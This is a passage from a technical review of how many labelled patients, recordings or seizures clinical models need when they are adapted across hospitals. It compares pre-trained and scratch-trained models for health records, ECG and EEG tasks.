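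Burkhart, Solo and colleagues (2026), in *Federated generative event models for tokenized electronic health records*, found that local training needed much less data to become competitive. They trained next-event networks with 77 million weights on 122,251 intensive-care stays from the University of Chicago, Northwestern Medicine and MIMIC-IV. In federated training, each hospital trains a copy of the network on its own records and sends only the weights to a central server, which averages them and returns the result for another round. Five to ten rounds gave nearly all the benefit. They then compared a network federated over two hospitals with one trained from scratch on growing numbers of stays at the third. The local network became competitive at about 3,000 stays, though the number varied between hospitals and was sometimes higher for AUPRC.

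The gap between 3,000 stays and 100,000 patients is smaller when measured in events. An intensive-care stay in this study produced 1,900 to 3,900 codes on average, depending on the hospital, so 3,000 stays hold roughly 6 to 12 million. The SickKids records contain 100 million events, only about 60 per patient. There, a network pre-trained from scratch matched the unchanged Stanford model with 10 to 20% of the records, or roughly 10 to 20 million events. The two studies differ in too many ways for a proper comparison, but for pre-training, the number of events seems a better unit than the number of patients.

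The 3,000 stays also measure only the data used to train the network, not the number of labels. According to Burkhart, Solo and colleagues' description of the method, the outcome classifiers learned from each hospital's own training set, which affects their headline result. Averaged over 12 outcomes, their best network lost 0.025 in AUROC when it came from another hospital, while LightGBM lost 0.079. But if the network's classifiers learned from the target hospital's labels, its score is for head-only fine-tuning with thousands of local labels, while the transferred LightGBM models had none. Some of the difference would then come from the labels, not from the network.

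Pooling records helped little when hospitals already had plenty of data. Compared with training on one hospital's full data, pooling all three hospitals' records raised the network's average AUROC by 0.006 and LightGBM's by 0.002. The smallest of the three had about 15,000 training stays. When each hospital trained its own models, LightGBM predicted death better than the network at all three, by 0.042 at Northwestern and by less elsewhere.

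### Seven thousand labels that helped and harmed

More labels do not always make adaptation safer. Burkhart, Ramadan and colleagues pre-trained a network on MIMIC-IV, fine-tuned it on Boston labels for four outcomes, and ran it on patients admitted to the University of Chicago from May 2020 onwards. They then fine-tuned it further on 6,997 earlier Chicago stays. These are the AUROCs:

| Outcome | Boston | Chicago, Boston labels only | Chicago, after fine-tuning on local labels |
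|---|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital | 0.910 | 0.914 | 0.892 |
| Stay over 7 days | 0.789 | 0.750 | 0.727 |
| Intensive care after day 1 | 0.795 | 0.615 | 0.766 |
| Ventilation after day 1 | 0.867 | 0.675 | 0.808 |

Chicago was a hard target for transfer. A typical record of the first 24 hours had about 400 codes in Chicago, compared with about 100 in Boston, and an outlier detector trained on the Boston data flagged nearly half of the Chicago stays. The pandemic had also changed which patients came to hospital and how doctors treated them.

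Training on local labels improved predictions for the two outcomes that depend on hospital policy and worsened them for the other two. A shortage of events does not explain the difference. The Chicago training stays included about 150 deaths and about 140 patients who went on a ventilator after the first day, yet the score for death fell and the score for ventilation rose by 0.13. The score for long stays also fell, although the sample included about 1,800 of them. The model already ranked Chicago patients by risk of death as well as it ranked Boston patients, so local labels could add little. They could make predictions worse because all the local training stays came from patients first admitted between 1 March and 5 April 2020, the first weeks of the pandemic.

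In the terms used for intensive care, 6,997 stays at one hospital were above the model's adaptation threshold for two outcomes and below it for the other two. Burkhart, Ramadan and colleagues did not train a model on local data alone, so their results cannot be used to find the local equivalent or the crossover point.

### Five hundred stroke patients

For a rare condition, a hospital may have only a few hundred patients, labelled or not. In *Enhanced Atrial Fibrillation Prediction in ESUS Patients with Hypergraph-based Pre-training*, Xie, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied 510 people who had had a stroke of unknown cause, 107 of whom later developed atrial fibrillation. Each had 1,529 diagnosis and medication features and 53 other measurements. The researchers pre-trained a network on 7,780 other stroke patients, either with labels for a different outcome (cognitive impairment) or with no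 labels, and used it to compress the 1,529 features into 32 numbers.

Logistic regression, random forests and gradient boosting performed at chance when trained on the raw features, with AUROCs of 0.49 to 0.51. When trained on the 32 numbers instead, they reached 0.58 to 0.63. Pre-training without labels worked almost as well as pre-training with them.

An AUROC of 0.62 is still poor. About 400 training patients are too few for a model with 1,529 inputs, so dropping most of the codes might have helped too. Xie and colleagues did not report a local model that used only the 53 other measurements, so their comparison does not rule this out.

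Xie and colleagues repeated the test on 1,717 stroke patients from MIMIC-IV. Pre-training still helped in most cases, but gradient boosting trained from scratch on the raw features was competitive. They suggest that compression blurs fine detail that boosted trees can use once there are enough patients. If so, boosted trees could catch up with pre-training at under 2,000 patients here, far below the figures from intensive care, because the source dataset was also small. However, the paper describes the MIMIC-IV outcome as atrial fibrillation before the stroke, so the prediction task may differ between the two cohorts.

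### Labels for ranking and labels for calibration

General language models offer another way to start without labels. *MedJev* (Lee, Sha and colleagues, 2026) further trained an open nine-billion-parameter model on clinical notes from MIMIC-IV. The model receives a patient's record as text with a question, such as whether the patient will die in hospital, and returns a probability directly. The study also trained two local-only models, boosted trees and a logistic regression on the words of the same text, with 25 to 1,000 labels and ten random draws at each size. MedJev's local equivalent is the number of labels at which one of these two models matches it.

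| Outcome | MedJev, no task labels (AUROC) | Labels a local model needed to match it | Better local model, up to 1,000 labels (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admission, predicted 2 hours after arrival in emergency | 0.742 | about 100 | 0.824 |
| Admission, predicted at emergency triage | 0.745 | about 200 | 0.809 |
| Stay over 7 days | 0.688 | about 200 | 0.734 |
| Readmission within 30 days | 0.671 | about 1,000 | 0.684 |
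| Death in hospital | 0.926 | not reached | 0.902 |

The pattern resembles the one in Chicago. The risk of death depends mostly on how ill the patient is, which a model can learn at any hospital. Admission also depends on available beds and local habits, which a model learns better from 100 or 200 local cases than from any amount of text.

These results probably overestimate how much MedJev would help at other hospitals, because its extra training used notes from the same Boston hospital that supplied the test patients. The underlying language model, without this extra training, is a fairer guide. It scored 0.899 for predicting death, about the same as boosted trees trained on up to 1,000 labels, and it predicted admission better than MedJev did.

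MedJev's average predicted risk of death was 31%, but only 2.6% of patients died, giving an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.286. Refitting an intercept and slope on 50 labelled patients cut the ECE to about 0.03, and the researchers recommend 50 to 200 labels for this. But at this death rate, 50 patients include one or two deaths, and a model that gave everyone a risk of zero would have an ECE of 0.026. Fifty labels are enough to lower the predictions to reflect how rare death is, which is useful, but too few to show whether a predicted risk of 20% is right.

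Lee, Sha and colleagues also report an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.007 for death after recalibration. With 200 labels, ECE ranged from 0.014 to 0.064 across the yes-or-no outcomes, so the 0.007 must come from a larger sample.

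## ECG: how many labelled recordings are needed

Outcomes such as death or a long stay are already in the patient's record, but an ECG diagnosis usually comes from a cardiologist reading the trace, so each label takes more work. ECGs vary less between hospitals than most other records do, which helped the Mayo software keep its accuracy at new sites. The number of labels a model needs depends on whether it has to adjust to one new person or to a new hospital with its own list of diagnoses.

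### Five minutes from a new patient

A monitor that follows one person classifies individual heartbeats. The Association for the Advancement of Medical Instrumentation (AAMI), an American standards body, sorts beats into five classes: normal beats, extra beats that start above the heart's main pumping chambers (supraventricular), extra beats that start in those chambers (ventricular), fusions of a normal and a ventricular beat, and beats that fit none of these. Its recommended practice allows a model to be trained on up to the first five minutes of a patient's own recording before testing.

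Most studies use the MIT-BIH Arrhythmia Database, a public set of 48 half-hour recordings from 47 people. Researchers usually leave out four recordings with paced beats and test on the last 25 minutes of the other 44. *Real-Time Patient-Specific ECG Classification by 1D Self-Operational Neural Networks* (2021) trains a separate network for each patient, usually on 500 to 700 beats. These include 245 beats drawn at random from one group of recordings and reused for every patient, plus the beats in the patient's own first five minutes. The test data contain 83,648 beats, or about 76 a minute, so five minutes provides about 380 labelled beats per patient. *LSTM-Based ECG Classification for Continuous Monitoring on Personal Wearable Devices* (2018) uses the same combination of shared and personal data.

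Of the 380 beats in a patient's first five minutes of recording, only a few may be abnormal. A patient who has a ventricular beat every two minutes will have two or three in that time. From the patient's own beats, the network mostly learns what their normal beat looks like, so it has to learn the abnormal classes from the shared training beats. *A Personalized Zero-Shot ECG Arrhythmia Monitoring System* (2022) trains each person's classifier only on that person's normal beats from the first five minutes. The method is zero-shot only in that it uses none of the patient's abnormal beats, and somebody still has to confirm that the training beats are normal.

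It is hard to tell from such scores how much the five minutes add, because that would require testing the same classifier with and without them on the same later beats. The scores also can't be compared with those from the inter-patient protocol, which trains and tests on different patients. *Global ECG Classification by Self-Operational Neural Networks with Feature Injection* (2022) calls the inter-patient protocol more realistic and notes that few studies use it. The five-minute test is also easier because it starts as soon as the training segment ends, with the same electrodes still in place. A half-hour recording cannot show whether the model still works the next day.

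A recent method needs no class labels from the patient. *Transport What Shares the Conduction Pathway* (2026) trained a model on MIT-BIH, froze it, and gave it the first five minutes of each new patient's recording with only the beat positions marked. The model has a prototype for each of four classes, a matrix that represents a typical beat. The method uses the five minutes to estimate one transformation for the patient and applies it to the normal and supraventricular prototypes, leaving the ventricular and fusion prototypes unchanged. Normal and supraventricular beats travel down the same conduction pathway, so a patient whose normal beats look unusual probably has unusual supraventricular beats too.

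In 493 people wearing single-channel chest patches, the adapted model did significantly better than the unadapted one, and also better than a version that adjusted only the normal class. The gain may be small, since even small improvements can be statistically significant with that many people. But the result suggests that much of the value of the first five minutes comes from the patient's ordinary beats, which are plentiful and may not need labels.

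### Updating a wearable

On a wearable device, battery use matters as well as the number of labels, because receiving a whole new network over Bluetooth uses a lot of energy. *MetaWearS* (Amirshahi, Toosi and colleagues, 2024) avoids this with a simpler kind of prototype. Its network turns each stretch of signal into a list of numbers, and averaging the lists from a few labelled examples of each class gives one prototype for normal signals and one for abnormal ones. A new stretch goes to the class with the nearer prototype. To train the network to recognise abnormalities in new patients, the method repeatedly builds prototypes from a few examples from some patients and scores the network on others.

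To update the device, they combine newly labelled examples with an equal number of old ones, recompute the two averages and send only the averages. The new examples therefore get half the weight however few there are, as in the toy model's equal mixture, which did harm when local data were very scarce. Because the network stays frozen, the method has the same limits as head-only fine-tuning.

After fine-tuning on a few samples, the system detected atrial fibrillation with an AUROC of 0.82 and epileptic seizures with 0.70. Another 16 minutes of labelled data raised the AUROC by 5.3% in the best case. Those minutes came from new people rather than the wearer, so the gain reflects adding patients to the training set. An update from the wearer's own signal might gain more or less. Sending prototypes instead of a whole model cut the energy for an update more than 400-fold.

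### Early evidence from 1% of the labels

At a new hospital, each label usually applies to a whole ten-second recording. Most patients in the public datasets have only one or two recordings, so the number of recordings is close to the number of patients.

Vaid, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *A foundational vision transformer improves diagnostic performance for electrocardiograms*, gave an early demonstration of how few recordings might be enough. They drew 8.5 million ECGs from five New York hospitals as images, hid 40% of the patches in each, and trained a network called HeartBEiT to predict what was missing. Then they fine-tuned it on between 1% and 100% of the labelled recordings for three diagnoses: weak pumping, hypertrophic cardiomyopathy (an inherited thickening of the heart muscle) and a type of heart attack called STEMI. These are the AUROCs with 1% of the labels:

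| Diagnosis | All training recordings | 1% of them | HeartBEiT | Best comparison network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak pumping | 511,491 | 5,114 | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| Hypertrophic cardiomyopathy | 78,831 | 788 | 0.77 | 0.72 |
| Heart attack (PTB-XL) | 17,449 | 174 | 0.88 | 0.84 |

HeartBEiT's lead mostly disappeared when all the labels were used. For heart attacks, with 174 recordings, its AUPRC was 0.56 against 0.47 for the next best network. With all 17,449 recordings, it was 0.67 against 0.68. Vaid and colleagues conclude that HeartBEiT needed about a tenth as many labels as the other networks.

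But the other networks had been pre-trained on ordinary photographs, so the tenfold saving is relative to that pre-training, not to random weights. The heart-attack result also depends on a single draw of 174 recordings, which at a rate of 5.7% would include about ten heart attacks. A different draw could have given quite a different score. Only the heart-attack task tested a new setting, because the hospital that Vaid and colleagues used for external validation had contributed ECGs to the pre-training.

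### Counting the labels saved

Li, Bonassi and colleagues (2026, *How Do Electrocardiogram Models Scale?*) directly compared pre-training with starting from random weights. They pre-trained more than 120 networks, with between 20,000 and 200 million weights, on up to 2.3 million Brazilian ECGs from the CODE collection. Some learned from CODE's labels, which cover six rhythm and conduction disorders, and others from the signals alone.

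Suppose that fine-tuning on D_F local recordings brings a network's loss (its error on test recordings) down to a certain level, and that the same network needs D_S recordings to reach that level from scratch. The saving is

D_T = D_S − D_F

If fine-tuning on 500 recordings does as well as training from scratch on 2,000, then D_T is 1,500. The local equivalent is a similar idea for a model with no local labels, while D_T follows the adapted model as labels accumulate and reaches zero at the crossover point. Li and colleagues describe it with a power law:

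D_T = k × D_F^γ1 × N^γ2

N is the number of weights in the network, and k and the two exponents are fitted separately for each task. If γ1 is 1, doubling the number of local labels doubles the saving. The saving grows faster than the number of labels if γ1 is above 1, and more slowly if it is below 1.

They fitted the law to transformers pre-trained on the six labels and then fine-tuned on six new tasks. Fine-tuning needed fewer recordings than training from scratch on all six. For four of them they give γ1, from which the last column follows:

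| Task | γ1 | Growth in the saving when local labels double |
|---|---|---|
| CSN, rhythms and other heart conditions (China) | 2.59 | 6.0 times |
| PTB-XL, rhythms (Germany) | 1.85 | 3.6 times |
| CPSC2018, nine ECG diagnoses (China) | 1.78 | 3.4 times |
| EchoNext, structural heart disease | 0.42 | 1.3 times |

In the example above, going from 500 to 1,000 labelled recordings would raise the saving from 1,500 recordings to about 5,100 with the CPSC2018 exponent, but only to about 2,000 with the EchoNext exponent.

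CSN, CPSC2018 and the PTB-XL rhythms all resemble the pre-training task. Four of the nine CPSC2018 classes (atrial fibrillation, delayed conduction between the upper and lower chambers, and left and right bundle branch block) are among the six labels the network learned in pre-training. It already has features that detect them, so the local labels only have to link those features to the new categories and teach it the remaining classes. A network that starts from random weights must first learn those features from the local labels.

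EchoNext's label comes from an ultrasound scan and is positive if the patient has at least one of several problems, such as a diseased valve or a thick heart wall. A network can learn to recognise six rhythm and conduction disorders without keeping the waveform details that hint at the problems in EchoNext's label. Another experiment by Li and colleagues supports this explanation. They pre-trained their transformers on different amounts of data, froze them and trained a head on EchoNext. According to their fits, ten times as many pre-training recordings cut the avoidable part of the loss by about 1% when pre-training used the six labels, and by about 57% when the network learned to predict hidden heartbeats instead. Predicting whole heartbeats requires the network to keep more of the waveform's detail.

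The exponents describe how the saving grows, not how large it is. The law can hold only over a limited range of sizes, because there would be no crossover point if the saving always grew faster than the number of labels. γ2 was negative in every task, so smaller pre-trained networks tended to bring larger savings. Transformers pre-trained on labels were usually the weakest of the four kinds of network in the study. Convolutional networks, which detect short local patterns in the signal, generally had the lowest loss on new datasets, and their savings may follow a different curve.

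### From percentages to recordings

Bazi, Aljuhani and colleagues (2026), in *A Hybrid CNN-State-Space-Attention Backbone*, report the scores needed to work out such savings by hand. They pre-trained a small network (4.2 million weights) without labels on 345,779 Brazilian ECGs by hiding three-quarters of each recording and having the network predict an internal representation of the hidden parts. They then fine-tuned it on three public datasets, with three random draws at each of the smaller training-set sizes.

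The table converts the reported sizes (1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 100% of each training set) into numbers of recordings and gives the F1 averaged over classes, in percent. Chapman is a Chinese collection with four rhythm classes, and PTB-XL has its usual five diagnostic groups.

| Dataset | Labelled recordings | From scratch | LoRA | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chapman | 69 | 59.2 | 87.0 | 86.6 |
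| Chapman | 344 | 76.1 | 88.4 | 88.8 |
| Chapman | 687 | 82.4 | 89.5 | 90.0 |
| Chapman | 1,374 | 87.1 | 90.4 | 90.8 |
| Chapman | 6,871 | 92.7 | 94.9 | 94.1 |
| CPSC2018 | 51 | 28.1 | 39.6 | 45.7 |
| CPSC2018 | 256 | 49.5 | 65.3 | 65.1 |
| CPSC2018 | 512 | 58.4 | 68.0 | 70.5 |
| CPSC2018 | 1,024 | 64.7 | 73.9 | 74.7 |
| CPSC2018 | 5,121 | 74.6 | 77.6 | 78.6 |
| PTB-XL | 130 | 43.0 | 43.4 | 45.5 |
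| PTB-XL | 648 | 51.0 | 52.1 | 52.6 |
| PTB-XL | 1,296 | 55.4 | 53.9 | 55.4 |
| PTB-XL | 2,591 | 57.4 | 57.8 | 57.2 |
| PTB-XL | 12,957 | 64.8 | 61.6 | 62.0 |

On Chapman, the pre-trained network did about as well with 69 recordings as the network trained from scratch did with 1,374, a saving of about 1,300 recordings. On CPSC2018, full fine-tuning on 256 recordings matched training from scratch on 1,024, and fine-tuning on 1,024 matched training from scratch on 5,121. The saving on CPSC2018 therefore grew from about 770 to 4,100 recordings as the fine-tuning set grew fourfold, which corresponds to a γ1 of about 1.2. The γ1 in the scaling study was also above 1, but higher, at 1.78.

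Chapman doesn't fit the pattern. With 1,374 recordings, the pre-trained network did roughly as well as a network trained from scratch would with an estimated 4,000 (by interpolation). The number of recordings saved only doubled, to about 2,600, while the number of labelled recordings grew twentyfold. Li and colleagues found an exponent γ1 of 2.59 on CSN, a larger collection that includes Chapman but has many more diagnostic labels. A hospital probably shouldn't use either exponent to predict how many labelled recordings it would save.

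Pre-training helped even less on PTB-XL. It gave a small gain up to 648 recordings, made no clear difference between 1,296 and 2,591, and, with the full training set, left the network about 3 points behind one trained from scratch. By this measure the crossover point is roughly 1,300 to 2,600 recordings. By AUROC there may be no crossover, because the pre-trained versions still ranked patients slightly better with all the labels (0.902 with LoRA and 0.899 with full fine-tuning, against 0.889 from scratch). Bazi and colleagues attribute the weaker result to the imbalance between PTB-XL's classes. The kind of diagnosis may matter too. To predict hidden stretches of a recording, a network has to learn the spacing of the beats, which shows the rhythm, but an old heart attack may show only as a subtle change in the shape of the beats.

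These counts leave out the validation recordings, as Guo and colleagues' counts did for coded records. Bazi and colleagues used another 640 to 1,637 labelled recordings to decide when to stop training, so the run with 51 training recordings used nearly 700 in total. They also kept only recordings with a single diagnosis, which makes the task easier than it would be in a hospital.

Simple local models can be hard to beat on ECG too. On Chapman, Bazi and colleagues quote an F1 of 96.5 for boosted trees that used age, sex and 230 hand-designed ECG measurements. Their best pre-trained version reached 95.6 in ten-fold cross-validation. The two tests probably used different splits, so the gap means little, but a hospital that only wants to classify common rhythms should try boosted trees first.

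### A longer list of diagnoses

If savings depend on how closely the new task resembles the pre-training, then pre-training on more diagnoses should help. Abreu, Paixão and colleagues (2025), in *CODE-II*, describe 2.7 million ECGs from 2.1 million Brazilian adults, which cardiologists labelled with 66 classes instead of the six in CODE. They pre-trained a convolutional network on these labels and fine-tuned it on 5% and 10% of PTB-XL's training set. That is about 870 and 1,750 recordings. (For Bazi and colleagues, who filtered the dataset first, 5% meant 648.)

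PTB-XL has five alternative sets of labels, which gives ten comparisons across the two sizes. The network came first or second in eight of them, against 13 other networks. Its overall average AUROC was 0.907. This was 8.7% higher than the same network with random starting weights, which therefore scored roughly 0.83.

With all the training labels, about 17,500 recordings, the CODE-II network's lead was much smaller. Its average AUROC over PTB-XL's five label sets and CPSC2018 was 0.941, compared with 0.925 for the best network trained from scratch, which had only 450,000 weights. The network trained from scratch scored higher than all eight of the other pre-trained models in the comparison. On these datasets, most pre-trained models were therefore past their crossover point by 17,500 recordings, but the CODE-II network was not.

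An older network from the same research group had a similar design and size but learned from 2.3 million ECGs with the six labels. The CODE-II network beat it by 0.015 on PTB-XL's rhythm labels (0.969 against 0.954) and by 0.040 on its waveform-shape labels (0.893 against 0.853). The six labels cover rhythm and conduction but little of the waveform's shape, so the gain is larger on shape, as one would expect if resemblance between the training labels and the new labels matters. Abreu and colleagues attribute the gains to the quality and breadth of the labels rather than to the network.

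They also tested the reverse case, in which a hospital uses a longer list of diagnoses than the source model was trained on. They trained networks on 15,000 patients with all 66 classes and tested them on 8,475 others. Their own network, trained from scratch, reached an AUROC of 0.951. Of eight public pre-trained models fine-tuned on the same patients, only one did better, with 0.953, and it had been pre-trained on earlier recordings from the same Brazilian telehealth network. Some diagnoses were so rare that the total number of recordings is almost irrelevant for them. For example, the 15,000 patients included 12 with dextrocardia (a heart on the right side of the chest).

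### Where pre-training helps even with all the labels

Li and colleagues also fine-tuned public models on all the available training data. ECGFounder had been pre-trained on 10 million labelled ECGs, and ECG-FM on 1.5 million unlabelled ones. The table compares the fine-tuned models' AUROCs on each task with the best AUROC among 14 networks trained from scratch.

| Task | Recordings in the dataset | Best from scratch | ECGFounder | ECG-FM |
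|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPSC2018, nine diagnoses | 6,877 | 0.962 | 0.968 | 0.969 |
| PTB-XL, average of five label sets | 21,799 | 0.919 | 0.925 | 0.913 |
| EchoNext, structural heart disease | 100,000 | 0.794 | 0.793 | 0.819 |
| MIMIC-IV, admission to intensive care | 40,180 | 0.706 | 0.762 | 0.789 |
| MIMIC-IV, death | 79,374 | 0.773 | 0.832 | 0.863 |
| MIMIC-IV, patient's sex | 198,509 | 0.823 | 0.915 | 0.941 |

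For the ordinary diagnoses in the first two rows, a few thousand recordings are enough for a network trained from scratch to score close to the pre-trained ones. The learning curve is nearly flat there, so even a lead of 0.006 could take many more labels to match. Pre-training improves the score most in the last three rows, which cover things a cardiologist does not normally read from an ECG. Their labels are also the easiest to obtain, because they come straight from the hospital record.

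ECG-FM's gains on those rows are not a clean test of transfer because, according to Abreu and colleagues, its pre-training data included ECGs from MIMIC-IV, PTB-XL and CPSC2018. ECGFounder was pre-trained on a different database and still beat the best scratch network by 0.056 to 0.092 on the three MIMIC-IV tasks. On EchoNext, ECGFounder gained nothing, while ECG-FM, which was pre-trained without labels, gained 0.025. This matches what Li and colleagues found with their own networks.

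The networks trained from scratch may have been at a disadvantage, because Li and colleagues adjusted the pre-trained models' settings for each dataset but took the scratch networks' settings from earlier benchmarks. Other researchers, discussed in a later section, found that fine-tuned ECG models often fail to beat scratch networks.

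## EEG: how many labelled people and recordings are needed

In ECG datasets, the number of recordings is nearly the same as the number of patients, but EEG recordings are much longer. A routine 20-minute EEG cut into two-second windows gives 600 training samples from one person, so a dataset can have many samples from very few people. *Is Limited Participant Diversity Impeding EEG-based Machine Learning?* (Bomatter and Gouk, 2025) cites a 2019 review of 154 deep-learning studies in which half of the datasets had fewer than 13 people and only six had more than 250.

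### More people or more windows

Bomatter and Gouk varied the number of people and the number of windows per person separately, using three public collections with more than 1,000 people each. The first task was to tell normal EEGs from abnormal ones in recordings from Temple University Hospital. The second was to separate healthy people from those with mild cognitive impairment or dementia in recordings from Chung-Ang University Hospital in South Korea. The third was sleep staging, which assigns each 30 seconds of a night's recording to one of five stages: wakefulness, rapid-eye-movement (REM) sleep, or one of three depths of non-REM sleep. They drew 25 random training sets of each size and always tested the models on people outside the training set.

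For the first two tasks, accuracy depended almost entirely on the number of people in the training set. For abnormal EEGs, extra windows from the same people did not improve accuracy substantially, and a training set of a given size gave better results when its windows came from more people. With 40 windows per person, accuracy rose steeply between 25 people and several hundred, then began to flatten. Bomatter and Gouk estimate that doubling the largest training set by recruiting another 1,600 people would raise accuracy by roughly one percentage point.

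In sleep staging, by contrast, 25 people with up to 640 labelled 30-second segments each were as useful as 400 people with five each. The smaller group requires more labelling, up to 16,000 segments instead of 2,000, but recording 25 people for a night is far easier than recording 400.

The difference probably arises because a person with dementia has the same label in every window, so the 300th window adds little to what a model can learn about dementia in other people, whereas a single night of sleep usually contains all five stages several times. Abnormal EEGs are also abnormal for many reasons, as Bomatter and Gouk point out, and a small group of patients will include only some of them.

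Learning theory gives a similar picture. With n people and m windows from each, the gap between a model's error on its training data and its error on new people shrinks roughly in proportion to

1/√n + 1/√(m × n)

With 25 people and 320 windows each, the two terms are 0.20 and 0.01. With the same total of 8,000 windows spread over 400 people, they are 0.05 and 0.01. Recording everyone for longer reduces only the second term, which is already small. The formula leaves out constants that depend on the task. The first term also matters less when people's EEGs are similar, which seems to be more the case for sleep.

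The same experiment also supports pre-training. LaBraM is a transformer pre-trained without labels on about 500 people from 16 datasets. Bomatter and Gouk fine-tuned all its weights to detect abnormal EEGs. The pre-trained network did as well with 10 to 20 windows per person (20 to 40 seconds of signal) as the same network trained from scratch did with 320 (nearly 11 minutes). Pre-training helped at every size except the smallest.

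Using fewer windows from each person saves no labelling in this task, because one label covers a whole recording. LaBraM trained from scratch is also a weak baseline. Two much smaller networks did slightly better on abnormal EEGs, and pre-training brought LaBraM level with them or slightly ahead.

### One person on both sides of a test

Testing a model on people who are also in its training data can hide the need for more people. After trimming to five minutes, the Korean recordings give 150 two-second windows per person. A random split of those windows would put about 120 from each of the 1,122 people in the training data and 30 in the test data. Each person has only one diagnosis, so a model could score well just by recognising people, as in the walking-speed example. More windows per person would make people easier to recognise and inflate the score further, so researchers might well conclude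 that a few people are enough.

Leakage probably inflates scores less in sleep staging, because knowing whose EEG it is does not reveal the stage. It can still inflate them, since the model learns what deep sleep looks like in a person it is later tested on. Phan, Chén and colleagues (2019), in *Towards More Accurate Automatic Sleep Staging via Deep Transfer Learning*, flag at least one earlier result in their comparison because its training and test sets were not split by person.

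Pre-training data can also include the test recordings, though without their labels. *EEG-FM-Compass*, a 2026 benchmark of 12 EEG foundation models on 13 datasets, marks every such overlap. It also recomputes each model's average rank without the overlapping datasets, and the leading models keep their order. This kind of overlap is therefore probably a smaller problem than shuffled windows, at least for deciding which model is best.

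### Sleep staging, from ten people to 657

Phan and colleagues showed early on that sleep staging transfers well to small groups. They trained networks on 200 people from a Montreal collection, then transferred the networks to three groups of 12 to 22 people. One group was 20 healthy young adults, recorded with an electrode at a different place on the scalp. For each person tested, the researchers trained on 15 others and used four more to decide when to stop training. They updated only the final classifier and the part of the network that reads the sequence of half-minute segments. The table gives accuracy in percent for the better of their two networks.

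| Signals used | Source model unchanged | Trained from scratch | Source model fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain | 81.2 | 82.2 | 85.2 |
| Brain and eye movements | 72.0 | 82.2 | 84.3 |
| Eye movements | 67.2 | 78.5 | 81.7 |

In every row, a local-only network trained on 15 local people beat the unchanged source model, so the local equivalent is below 15 people. Fine-tuning on the same 15 people beat training from scratch by 2 to 3 points and the unchanged model by 4 points with brain signals alone and 12 to 15 points in the other two rows. Fifteen people still provide many labels, because most were recorded for two nights, which at eight hours a night comes to nearly 29,000 labelled half-minutes.

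Another group wore a strip of electrodes around the ear. On their recordings, the unchanged model's accuracy was 10.6%, below the 20% expected from guessing at random among five stages. Fine-tuning on nine people made the model usable, but it was on average only 1.4 points better than training from scratch. A source model that fails before adaptation can therefore still be a slightly better starting point than random weights.

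*Learning the relative composition of EEG signals using pairwise relative shift pretraining* (2025) extends the curve to much larger groups. The researchers pre-trained a transformer with 12.7 million weights to estimate how far apart in time pairs of one-second pieces of EEG were, with the positions of most pieces hidden. They compared this with three other pre-training tasks. They fine-tuned each network on 10 to 657 people from Massachusetts General Hospital, using five random groups at each size, and tested it on 117 others.

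All four kinds of pre-training beat the same network trained from scratch. Pre-training on the new task worked best with 10 people, and the differences among the four shrank as people were added. The researchers report no number of people at which the network trained from scratch caught up, so it may need more than 657.

This test favours pre-training in two ways. First, the pre-training data included unlabelled nights from the same hospital, though not from the test patients, so the curve applies best to a sleep laboratory with more than a thousand unlabelled nights of its own. Second, the comparison network was a large transformer. On the same public collection, Bomatter and Gouk found that a plain convolutional network did markedly better than a transformer when both started from random weights. A hospital that compared the pre-trained model with a small network would probably reach the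 crossover point with fewer labels.

### Seizures: other patients' or the patient's own

Researchers build seizure detectors in three ways. A patient-independent detector is trained on other people's seizures and works as soon as the electrodes are on. A patient-specific detector is trained only on the patient's own recording, so it cannot be built until the patient has had a seizure and someone has labelled it. A patient-adapted detector starts as a patient-independent one and is then trained further on the patient's own data.

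*Clinical translation of machine learning algorithms for seizure detection in scalp electroencephalography* (2024), a systematic review, concludes that patient-independent detectors seem to perform about as well as patient-specific ones. However, this conclusion is based on comparing papers that used different patients and tests, and a direct comparison suggests otherwise. The review also notes that an intensive-care unit has no time to train a model on each patient.

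*EEG-FM-Compass* compares two ways of training models on CHB-MIT, the public recordings from children. In the first, models learn from the other patients. In the second, they learn only from the test patient's first seizure and the ten minutes before it, and are then tested on that patient's later seizures, the same order as in real use. The scores are balanced accuracy in percent.

| Model | Labels from other patients | Labels from the patient's first seizure |
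|---|---|---|
| Conformer, from scratch | 78.6 | 91.6 |
| TSception, from scratch | 74.4 | 90.9 |
| EEGNet, from scratch | 77.4 | 88.5 |
| ShallowConvNet, from scratch | 80.2 | 85.8 |
| Spectral power with a simple classifier | 69.1 | 77.7 |
| CBraMod, pre-trained | 74.2 | 88.5 |
| Neuro-GPT, pre-trained | 73.3 | 83.1 |
| LUNA, pre-trained | 78.1 | 72.3 |

One seizure from the target patient was more useful for training than all the other patients' seizures, for every model except LUNA. Pre-training did not help. The best fully fine-tuned foundation model, CBraMod, only matched EEGNet, a small convolutional network. Several others did much worse, including BENDR, which scored 54%, barely better than guessing.

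The test is much easier than monitoring a patient. Its only seizure-free signal is the ten minutes before each seizure, and balanced accuracy does not measure how often false alarms occur. A detector that wrongly flagged 5% of ten-second windows would produce more than 400 false flags in a seizure-free day. The benchmark also fine-tuned the foundation models straight from general pre-training. It did not test training a detector on other patients' labelled seizures first and then adapting it to the new patient, which is the more obvious approach for a hospital.

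*Adapting Tensor Kernel Machines to Enable Efficient Transfer Learning for Seizure Detection* (2025) tests transfer with a compact, non-neural classifier. The researchers trained a patient-independent detector and adapted it to each of 15 patients using one seizure and some seizure-free signal. They compared the adapted detector with the unadapted one and with a patient-specific detector trained on the same data. The adapted detector was the best of the three for nine patients but did worse than the unadapted detector for five others.

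One labelled seizure is enough for adaptation to improve the detector for about two-thirds of these patients, but not for the rest. A single seizure may differ from the patient's next one, and a detector that already works well has more room to get worse. A hospital with only one labelled seizure cannot tell which group a patient is in, because it needs at least a second seizure to test the adapted detector against the original.

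Few patients have enough recorded seizures to show how the benefit of fine-tuning grows with more of them. *Efficient Patient Fine-Tuned Seizure Detection with a Tensor Kernel Machine* (2024), an earlier study of the same kind of classifier, required at least five temporal-lobe seizures per patient. Only six patients in the largest public seizure collection met its conditions, and they had a median of nine seizures. More seizures are not always better. In *A Composable Channel-Adaptive Architecture for Seizure Classification* (2025), fine-tuning on one seizure worked best for long-term recordings from inside the skull.

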